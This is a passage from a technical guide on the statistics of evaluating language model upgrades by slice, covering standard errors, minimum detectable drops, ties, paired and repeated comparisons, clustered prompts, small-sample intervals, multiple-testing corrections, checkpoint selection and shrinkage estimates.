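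Leave ties aside for now, and score each comparison 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the true win rate is *p*, a win lies 1 − *p* above the average and a loss lies *p* below it. The variance of one score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent comparisons divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one:

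$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of measured win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For the factual slice, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points either way.

| Slice | Prompts | Win rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 700 | 60% | 1.9 | 56.4% to 63.6% |
| Coding | 150 | 42% | 4.0 | 34.1% to 49.9% |
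| Non-English | 100 | 44% | 5.0 | 34.3% to 53.7% |
| Factual | 50 | 40% | 6.9 | 26.4% to 53.6% |
| **All prompts** | **1,000** | **54.7%** | **1.6** | **51.6% to 57.8%** |

The overall gain is clear. The new model loses on three slices, but only the coding slice has an interval that excludes 50%, and only by a tenth of a point. The factual slice has the lowest win rate and the widest interval, so the new model could be losing nearly three quarters of factual comparisons or could be slightly better than the old one. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

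### The smallest drop a slice can reveal

The *minimum detectable drop* is the smallest true drop that a test on a slice of a given size will detect with a stated probability. That probability is the test's *power*, commonly set at 80%. The team also has to choose a false positive rate. When the models are equally good, a two-sided 5% test will still find a difference 5% of the time, split evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses.

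If the models are equal, the standard error is 0.5/√*n*, so the test reports a loss when the measured win rate is below 0.5 − 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*. If the true win rate is *p*, 80% of measured win rates lie below *p* plus 0.84 standard errors. The slice has 80% power when these two points coincide, and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{0.5 - p}\right)^2 .$$

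For a true win rate of 40%, the fraction is 13.9 and its square is 194.

| True win rate | Drop below 50% (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 47 |
| 35% | 15 | 85 |
| 40% | 10 | 194 |
| 42% | 8 | 305 |
| 45% | 5 | 783 |
| 47% | 3 | about 2,180 |
| 48% | 2 | about 4,900 |

A slice needs about 2/d² prompts to detect a drop of d, where d is a fraction, so a 10-point drop needs about 2/0.1², or 200 prompts. If only losses matter, a team can use a one-sided 5% test, which lowers that number to 153.

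In the running example, the minimum detectable drop is 5.3 points for chat, 11.3 for coding, 13.8 for non-English prompts and 19.3 for factual questions. If the true win rate on factual questions is 40%, a 10-point loss, the test will detect it only about 29% of the time. The test detects a loss on this slice only when the measured win rate is 36% or lower, so any loss it detects will be measured as at least 14 points.

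Judge errors raise these numbers further, because they pull the measured win rate towards 50%. Detecting a true win rate of 40% takes 305 prompts instead of 194 if the judge is right 90% of the time, and over 1,200 if it is right 70% of the time.

### Ties

A tie scores half a point, close to the average, so it adds little variance. If ties make up a share *t* of the comparisons, the variance of one score is *p*(1 − *p*) − *t*/4. The coding slice had 51 wins, 24 ties and 75 losses. Its standard error is 3.7 points instead of 4.0, and its interval runs from 34.8% to 49.2%, so the coding loss is a little clearer than it first appeared. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the Llama 3 technical report used the yes-or-no formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

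Ties reduce the standard error, but they also pull the win rate towards 50%, so they don't make losses easier to find. Suppose 40% of prompts end in a tie and the new model wins 40% of the rest. Its win rate is 44%, and detecting that loss takes about 325 prompts. About 195 of those will have a winner, which is almost the same number of prompts that a slice without ties would need. A team that expects many ties should divide the number in the table by the share of comparisons it expects to have a winner.

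### Two scores on the same prompts

A win rate compares the models prompt by prompt. When each answer gets its own score, as with unit tests, the team should compare prompt by prompt too. Both models tend to fail the same hard prompts, and taking the difference on each prompt cancels much of that shared difficulty. Miller gives the number of independent questions needed for such a *paired* comparison of models A and B:

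$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

- δ is the smallest difference in average score that the team wants to detect.
- $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$ set the false-positive rate and the power. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.
- ω² is the variance between questions. Each model has an expected score on each question, and ω² measures how much the gap between those two expected scores varies from one question to the next. It equals Var($x_A$) + Var($x_B$) − 2 Cov($x_A$, $x_B$), where *x* is the expected score, so it is small when the models find the same questions hard.
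- σ² is the variance between repeated answers by one model to the same question, averaged over the questions.
- *K* is the number of answers the team samples from each model per question.

In Miller's example, two models have expected scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no variance between repeated answers. He takes ω² to be 1/9 and finds that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions. However, those assumptions give ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which requires only 727. In a related example with 198 questions and σ² = 1/6 for both models, Miller reports that increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With ω² at 1/12, it falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. The correction doesn't change his general advice, but his suggestion that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions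 depends on the rough figure of 969.

A team without earlier results can't estimate these variances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a shortcut based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of the paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's own score. For 150 coding prompts and an 80% pass rate, this standard error is 3.3 points, and multiplying it by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable drop of about 9 points. Ignoring the pairing would raise that minimum to about 13 points.

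### More answers or more prompts

Suppose the team can't find more factual questions but can easily have both models answer the existing 50 again. It averages the verdicts on each prompt first and then averages over prompts. With *K* comparisons per prompt, the standard error of the win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{between}} + v_{\text{within}}/K}{n}},$$

where the first variance is between prompts, in the new model's chance of winning, and the second is between repeated comparisons on the same prompt.

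If the new model has a 40% chance of winning on each of 50 prompts, all the variance is within prompts, and running ten comparisons per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error from 6.9 points to 2.2. If it always wins on the same 20 prompts and always loses on the other 30, repeating comparisons leaves the standard error at 6.9 points, and only adding prompts reduces it. If a quarter of the variance is between prompts, ten comparisons per prompt reduce the standard error to 3.9 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 3.5.

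Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

Wang studied differences between pairs of models, and found that the variance between repeated answers usually exceeded the variance between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with about 50% accuracy had to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with many averaged answers to between 2 and 4. (These are the differences that just pass the test. Detecting a true difference 80% of the time requires one about 1.4 times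 as large.)

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A single model's score varies mainly because some problems are much harder than others, and a paired comparison cancels most of that variation. Zhou and colleagues also used a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On one benchmark, Wang found that the questions caused most of the noise in paired comparisons when the temperature was 0.2, while the answers caused most of it at 0.8.

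Repeated answers may be especially useful for comparing checkpoints of the same policy. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error due to the models' answers. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. All of Wang's data come from questions with right and wrong answers, so the ratio may differ for a judge's verdicts on chat.

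If prompts are free and only answers cost money, one answer per prompt is best until the prompts run out, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows. Any money left should go to repeated answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds a third option, rewording each question. On MMLU, where about 80% of the variance lay between questions, its plan was to spend the budget on new questions first and then on rewordings.

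If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and another comparison on an existing prompt costs $c_g$, the best number of comparisons per prompt is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{v_{\text{between}}} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}},$$

which is the formula of Zhou and colleagues applied to comparisons. Suppose an expert-written factual question costs as much as 25 comparisons. If a quarter of the variance is between prompts, the team should compare answers eight or nine times per prompt. With the variance ratio that Zhou and colleagues measured for single models, it should do so two or three times. They recommend a small pilot with two or three runs per problem to find out which situation applies.

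Ten comparisons on each of 50 prompts are not 500 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling five runs per problem as if they were independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be. Resampling methods also have to keep all the answers to a prompt together. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which had 200 prompts and eight answers per model to each, every resampled prompt has to include all eight answers from every model. An exception is a fixed list of requests that have to keep working, such as a customer's ten most common queries. The team doesn't need to generalise to other prompts, so only the variance between answers to the same prompt matters, and more repetitions will always help.

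Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the evaluation to reduce the variance between answers to the same question. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero removes that variance but triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce. The team would also be testing a setting that its users may never see.

### Prompts that share a source

All the formulas so far assume independent prompts. Ten questions about one document, or ten versions of one template, tend to succeed or fail together. If each source supplies *m* prompts and the correlation between results from the same source is ρ, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*,

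$$1 + (m - 1)\rho .$$

When ρ = 0, the prompts count as independent, and when ρ = 1, each source counts as one prompt no matter how many versions the team writes.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing several problems from the same template affects the noise in a score. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. A small maths model's score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so the design effect was 7.7 and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Adding more problems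 per template would hardly have helped, since going from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by about 2%.

Correlation within a source can also be much weaker. In SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 code repositories, it was typically below 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories estimated the score only about as precisely as 26 random tasks. These figures are for one system's score. A win rate could have a different correlation because comparing two models cancels some of the difficulty they share. A team should therefore estimate ρ from its own wins and losses.

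Translations of the same prompt also share a source. MGSM consists of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points for a real model when treating all 2,500 prompts as independent, and 1.62 points after grouping the translations of each question. This problem affects a combined non-English slice but not a single-language slice, which contains each question only once. If the 100 non-English prompts in the running example were 20 requests in five languages each, with a correlation of 0.3, they would give about as much information as 45 independent prompts, and the 95% margin would grow from 10 points to 14.

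*Clustered standard errors*, which Miller recommends, estimate the correlation ρ from the evaluation's own results. This works poorly with few sources. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Taking ρ from earlier results and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect raised this coverage to 94% or more. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. A team that saves its evaluations of previous checkpoints already has such data.

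### Intervals for small slices

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which averages of many independent results follow a nearly normal distribution. Miller considers this approximation good enough for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many evaluations are too small. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They also argue that a large benchmark divided into sub-tasks should count as many small ones, and slicing divides an evaluation in the same way.

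The worst failures come near 0% and 100%. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 harmful prompts, its measured violation rate is zero and so is the standard error, as if the team were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96. For zero violations in 50 prompts, it runs from 0% to 7.1%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely, and this gives nearly the same upper limit, 7.0%. For the difference between two pass rates on the same small slice, only their Bayesian methods were reliable.

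Their simulations treated every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so they include many extreme cases. Win rates near 50% are much less affected. The Wilson interval for the factual slice runs from 27.6% to 53.8%, close to the one in the table.

A borderline result is more sensitive to the choice of method. If every coding comparison were a win or a loss, the Wilson interval would reach 50.0% and no longer rule out equal performance. A Bayesian interval that treats wins, ties and losses as three separate outcomes runs from about 35% to 49%. A team should choose its method before seeing the results, since the choice could decide whether coding counts as a regression here.

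Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum number of questions for the normal approximation, because the right number depends too much on the circumstances. The better methods take only a few lines of code, so a team may as well use them for every slice.

### Dividing 1,000 prompts among slices

The running example divides its prompts in proportion to traffic, which gives a precise estimate of the average but an imprecise one for the factual slice. Making the slices equal in size improves the factual estimate but makes the average less precise. The table gives the number of prompts, followed by the standard error in points if the models are equally good.

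| Slice | Proportional | Equal | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 700 (1.9) | 250 (3.2) | 400 (2.5) |
| Coding | 150 (4.1) | 250 (3.2) | 200 (3.5) |
| Non-English | 100 (5.0) | 250 (3.2) | 200 (3.5) |
| Factual | 50 (7.1) | 250 (3.2) | 200 (3.5) |
| **Traffic-weighted average** | **(1.6)** | **(2.3)** | **(1.9)** |

Equal slices reduce the minimum detectable drop on factual questions from 19.3 points to 8.8, but make the average only as precise as 476 prompts allocated in proportion to traffic would. The compromise has enough prompts to detect a 10-point drop in every slice. If the team can add 300 prompts, it could instead keep all 700 chat prompts and bring each of the other slices up to 200, which would make the estimates for the average and for every slice except chat more precise.

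With equal slices, the plain mean of all the results no longer represents traffic, so the team has to weight each slice's win rate by its share of traffic. Each chat prompt then counts 2.8 times and each factual prompt 0.2 times. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of estimate is correct on average however a team divides the prompts among slices, so the division affects only its precision. This holds as long as the team picks prompts at random within each slice and every slice has at least one.

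*Neyman allocation* gives each slice prompts in proportion to $w_s S_s$, where $w_s$ is the slice's share of traffic and $S_s$ is the standard deviation of its scores. This minimises the variance of the traffic-weighted average for a fixed total number of prompts. That variance is a sum of terms $a_s/n_s$, where $n_s$ is the number of prompts in slice $s$ and $a_s = w_s^2 S_s^2$. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) minimises a sum of this form by making each $n_s$ proportional to $\sqrt{a_s}$.

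Neyman allocation helps when some slices have much more variable scores than others. Liu and colleagues grouped questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied, then used that model to estimate each group's variability. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the squared error of the overall score by up to 28% compared with random sampling. Bad estimates of variability can give a worse result than random sampling would, according to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024).

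However, Neyman allocation optimizes the wrong quantity for finding regressions. Win rates between 40% and 60% have almost the same standard deviation, so in the running example it would assign 698 prompts to chat and 50 to factual questions, almost the same as the original division. If the team cares equally about the precision of every slice, $a_s$ is $S_s^2$ and the best division gives each slice nearly the same number of prompts. It's usually simpler to decide how large a drop would matter in each slice, look up the number of prompts needed to detect it, and check whether the team can evaluate that many in total.

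### When to merge slices or report "not measured"

Some slices will stay too small. If the 100 non-English prompts cover five languages equally, each language has 20 prompts and a minimum detectable drop of almost 30 points. The earlier example has 240 combinations of task, language and difficulty, and giving each one 194 prompts would take over 46,000 prompts.

Merging the five languages lowers the minimum detectable drop to 13.8 points, but only for a loss that they share. If one language loses 30 points and the others stay the same, the merged slice loses 6 points, which the team will probably miss. Merging therefore makes sense for slices that are likely to get better or worse together, such as two closely related languages in the same script. The team should decide which slices to merge before it sees the results, or it could merge a bad slice into a good one.

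If no sensible merger exists, the honest result is "not measured", together with the interval, because a team might read "no significant loss" as "no loss". *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how much model judges depend on the wording of their instructions, shows how common undersized samples can be. On three of its four tasks, roughly half of the individual results came from samples too small to detect an effect as large as the one measured, so a small estimate from one of those samples is not evidence of a small effect.

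School testing has a precedent for withholding results. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, reports a group's results in its national assessment only if they rest on at least 62 students. NCES chose that minimum to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, with a design effect of two. For a 5% test with 80% power, the formula gives 7.85/0.5² × 2, or about 63. The same minimum would be too low for win rates, because half a standard deviation of a win rate is 25 points. Even with 62 independent prompts, the minimum detectable drop is more than 17 points. A team that cares about a 10-point loss needs a threshold of about 200.

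Such a rule affects small groups most. *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods*, from the American Institutes for Research, notes that the 62-student rule often suppresses results for demographic minorities, and tests whether statistical models could supply the missing results. In a language model evaluation, the unmeasured slices will often be languages that few people on the team speak. Collecting prompts for them should take priority over adding a few hundred more to the chat slice. The next section explains how the team can borrow some information from other slices until then.

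## Reading many slices at once and setting a release rule

Even when every slice has enough prompts, a team that tests many slices will see false alarms. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on 20 independent slices, and the team tests each slice for a loss at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The expected number of false alarms is proportional to the number of tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests where no real effect exists, about three of which would still appear to find one.

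Both figures assume that the tests use the right standard error. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the usual formula for yes-or-no results predicts, especially when models act as agents. If the real standard error is 1.5 times the assumed one, a 5% test for a loss gives a false alarm about 14% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 slices rises to 95%.

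### Correcting for the number of slices

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as bad as the measured one if the two models are equally good. A 5% test flags a slice when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The *Bonferroni correction* divides that limit by the number of slices. This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false alarm, at or below 5%, even if the slices overlap.

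*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and flags at least as many slices. With *m* slices, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. It has four steps:

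1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to *m*.
2. Give rank *i* the limit 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
3. Find the last rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that slice and every slice ranked before it.

Here is an invented evaluation in ten languages:

| Rank | Slice | p-value for a loss | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hindi | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
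| 2 | Thai | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Swahili | 0.0170 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Korean | 0.0190 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | French | 0.0300 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | Five others | 0.12 to 0.90 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Bonferroni's limit is 0.005 for every slice, so it flags only Hindi. Holm also flags Thai but stops at Swahili. In the Benjamini–Hochberg column, Korean is the last slice within its limit, so the procedure flags the first four slices, including Swahili, which misses its own limit. With no correction, the team would also flag French.

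The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers the list of passing tests as a whole. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the procedure to 166 tests, of which 77 pass. At a 5% false discovery rate, about four of those 77 could be false positives, but the procedure doesn't identify which ones. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related tests. The paper describes such a positive relationship as plausible when tests share questions and a starting model, and slices that share prompts are often related in this way too.

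### What corrections miss

Each correction makes real regressions harder to find. Suppose each of 20 slices has 153 prompts, enough for a one-sided 5% test to detect a 10-point drop 80% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting that drop falls to 37%, and getting back to 80% takes about 330 prompts per slice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.11. Of ten pairs of models 2 to 5 points apart, four were indistinguishable before the correction and six after it. Of 17 pairs 5 to 15 points apart, 16 were still distinguishable after the correction.

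Benjamini–Hochberg misses fewer regressions than Bonferroni when many slices have got worse together, because its limit rises from the smallest p-value to the largest. When only one slice has got worse, such as Telugu, the two methods are about equally likely to miss it, because they set the same limit for the smallest p-value.

Retesting flagged slices can use prompts better than a Bonferroni correction. The team tests all 20 slices at the 5% level, then retests any flagged slice at 5% on fresh prompts. An unchanged slice fails both tests 0.25% of the time, so the chance of any false alarm across all 20 is still about 5%. With 153 prompts per test, the team catches a 10-point drop 64% of the time, compared with 37% under Bonferroni, and needs extra prompts only for the flagged slices.

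The result also depends on which tests the team corrects together. The sycophancy paper puts all its tests in one family, while *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a comparison of human and model writing, applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately to families of 20. If ten separate families each have a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can be 40%. *Resolution Diagnostics* declares its families before looking at any p-values, so no one can choose the grouping that gives the answer they prefer.

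In the running example, the p-values for a loss are 0.016 for coding (allowing for its ties), 0.08 for factual questions and 0.12 for non-English prompts. With four slices, Bonferroni and Holm require the smallest p-value to be 0.0125 or less, so neither flags coding. Benjamini–Hochberg could still flag it if a larger p-value were within its own limit, but the factual and non-English ones are above theirs (0.025 and 0.0375), and chat improved. All three corrections therefore fail to flag the example's one clear regression, even though the coding win rate is still 42% and the evidence about it hasn't changed.

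### Testing every checkpoint

A team that evaluates ten checkpoints on 20 slices runs 200 tests and should expect about ten false alarms if nothing has changed. These alarms tend to repeat because every checkpoint answers the same prompts. If the 50 factual questions happen to suit the old model, each new checkpoint will look worse on them. A second alarm from the next checkpoint is therefore only weak evidence of a real regression, and testing on fresh prompts is a better check.

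Choosing the checkpoint with the best measured results causes the opposite error. If ten checkpoints are equally good at coding and their errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high, or about 6 points with 150 prompts. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a search in which every candidate model was slightly worse than permitted. Each candidate had to pass a test that would wrongly approve it no more than 5% of the time. When the simulated team tried 100 candidates and released any that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% limit by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' scores were independent, so trying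 many candidates would add less risk if they were neighbouring checkpoints, which behave alike.

A team can avoid dividing the 5% in two ways. It can choose its checkpoint on one set of prompts and test only that checkpoint on another. Or it can fix an order for the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. With a fixed order, an unsafe model can be released only if the first unsafe one passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. If developers repair a failed checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a new attempt that generally needs new test data.

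### A commercial upgrade, question by question

Xu and Wu ran hundreds of tests at once to see what changed in three upgrades of OpenAI's models: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they asked each model 900 questions 50 times each, collecting 135,000 answers in total. The questions included 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and the 300 IFBench prompts described earlier.

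For each question and upgrade, Xu and Wu compared the two models' correct-answer counts using *Fisher's exact test*, which calculates how often a split at least as uneven would occur if the 100 answers were assigned to the two models at random. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% within each combination of upgrade and benchmark. A question counted as reliably changed only if its result remained significant after this correction and its pass rate moved by at least 20 points.

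| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 → Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
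| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 → Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

The average rose in six of the nine rows, but in each of those six, scores fell reliably on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. The 8.3% comes from IFBench in the upgrade to GPT-5.5, where scores rose on 34 prompts and fell on 25 while the average gained 1.9 points. Scores on the remaining questions, between 54% and 80% in each row, changed by less than 20 points with reasonable certainty.

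The inconclusive questions may include further regressions. If a model drops from 25 correct answers out of 50 to 15, it has lost 20 percentage points, but the change is not significant even under an uncorrected Fisher test. The percentages also come from benchmarks that Xu and Wu selected, after screening eleven, because the models often gave mixed results on them. A benchmark that the models had nearly mastered would probably show less change.

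Xu and Wu checked for noise with a *permutation null*: they pooled each question's 100 answers, randomly relabelled 50 as the old model's and 50 as the new one's, and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of questions flagged was zero in every row. This check can't establish their conclusion that every reliably changed question lies above the noise. When no question has really changed, Benjamini–Hochberg flags any question in no more than about 5% of shuffles, so the 95th percentile was almost bound to be zero. In the real data, where many questions did change, the procedure allows about one in 20 flagged changes to be a false alarm, or up to 23 of the 457 across all nine rows. The number is probably lower because Fisher's test is conservative.

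A single answer per model was a much less reliable way to find regressions than the 50 repetitions. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions in the full data. Of the 202 reliable regressions, 105 showed no change in the single answers.

The study finds regressions in single questions, not in slices. The 25 IFBench prompts that got worse may share one kind of instruction or have nothing in common. Li and colleagues favour slices over single items, as does *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing which slices to retest after a change.

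Xu and Wu break their SuperGPQA results down by subject but don't test the differences. In the upgrade to GPT-5.5, scores fell in only two subjects, by 3.2 points in medicine and 27.5 points in military science. Medicine had just 57 questions, and military science had four. Even with 50 answers to each question, four questions provide very little evidence about performance in military science as a whole. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

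### Borrowing information from other slices

A small slice's result is less noisy when combined with what the other slices suggest. This is *shrinkage*. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use an *empirical Bayes* estimator, which learns from the data how much to shrink:

$$\hat\mu_s = \frac{A}{A+\sigma_s^2}\,z_s + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{A+\sigma_s^2}\,m_s .$$

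Here $z_s$ is the slice's measured result, $\sigma_s$ its standard error, and $m_s$ a prediction based on the other slices. *A* is the variance of the true results around their predictions. To estimate it over *G* slices, Fogliato and colleagues take the spread of the measured results and subtract the part that noise explains:

$$A = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{G}\sum_s \left[(z_s - m_s)^2 - \sigma_s^2\right]\right).$$

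Suppose the factual slice has a measured win rate of 40% with a standard error of 7 points. The slices average 50%, and their true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, so *A* is 25. The slice's own result gets a weight of 25/(25 + 49), or 34%, and the average gets the other 66%. The estimate is 0.34 × 40 + 0.66 × 50, or about 46.6%. Applying the same average and spread to the whole running example gives:

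| Slice | Measured win rate | Weight on own result | Shrunken win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 88% | 58.8% |
| Coding | 42% | 61% | 45.1% |
| Non-English | 44% | 50% | 47.0% |
| Factual | 40% | 34% | 46.6% |

Factual questions had the lowest measured win rate, but after shrinkage coding has the lowest estimate because its 150 prompts give its measured rate more weight. The shrunken factual estimate is still uncertain, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the assumptions hold, there is roughly a one in three chance that the true win rate on factual questions is below 45%.

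The estimates depend heavily on those assumptions, and four slices are far too few to estimate the spread. If the team leaves out chat and shrinks the other three slices towards their own average of 42%, their win rates vary less than noise alone would produce, so the formula sets *A* to zero and gives all three a win rate of 42%. The factual slice's estimate is therefore 46.6% or 42%, depending on which slices the team considers similar to it.

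Fogliato and colleagues tested the estimator on question-answering datasets with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups, counting each model's results on a topic as one subgroup. They compared estimates from small samples with accuracy on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was about 30% lower than with the measured results alone and 20% lower than with the predictions alone. The confidence intervals were a fifth narrower, but some contained the true value less often than the intended 95%. The gain came mostly from small subgroups. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most subgroups were large, the measured results alone were slightly better.

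The predictions used the wording of each topic, the model's own confidence and which model had answered. Removing the topic information made little difference. For any one model, the predictions were nearly the same across tasks, so the estimator mostly pulled each subgroup towards that model's average. This works well when a model is about equally good at everything, and works worst when a regression is confined to one slice.

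Later work builds shrinkage into a model of the whole evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses *hierarchical Bayesian models* for evaluations with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, finds that ignoring these levels biases estimates and can create false differences between models. Prompts without labels can also have hidden structure. For cases where data are limited and prompts are not independent, Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* groups prompts by similarity of meaning within a hierarchical Bayesian model.

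### Whether shrinkage hides the worst slice

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug works on average but may fail in some group of patients. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 trials, each with 1,000 patients in 25 overlapping subgroups. The treatment had no effect in one subgroup, which held 30% of the patients, and worked in all the others. That subgroup had the worst estimated result in 51% of trials without shrinkage and in 63% to 67% with it, depending on the method. The likely reason is that small subgroups often look worst by chance, and shrinkage moves the noisiest results the most.

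The same methods also made the useless treatment appear to reduce the rate of relapse or death in that subgroup by 9% to 21% on average. Intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 73% to 93% of the time. Without shrinkage, the estimate for the subgroup was correct on average.

In a real trial, nobody knows which subgroup is truly worst, so people look at the one with the worst result. For that subgroup, the unshrunken estimates exaggerated the rate of relapse or death by about a third, and their intervals contained the true value 81% of the time. The shrunken estimates were within about 12% of the true value on average, and their intervals contained it 89% to 93% of the time. Shrinkage therefore gives a more accurate estimate for the slice that looks worst, though it still makes the truly worst slice look better than it is.

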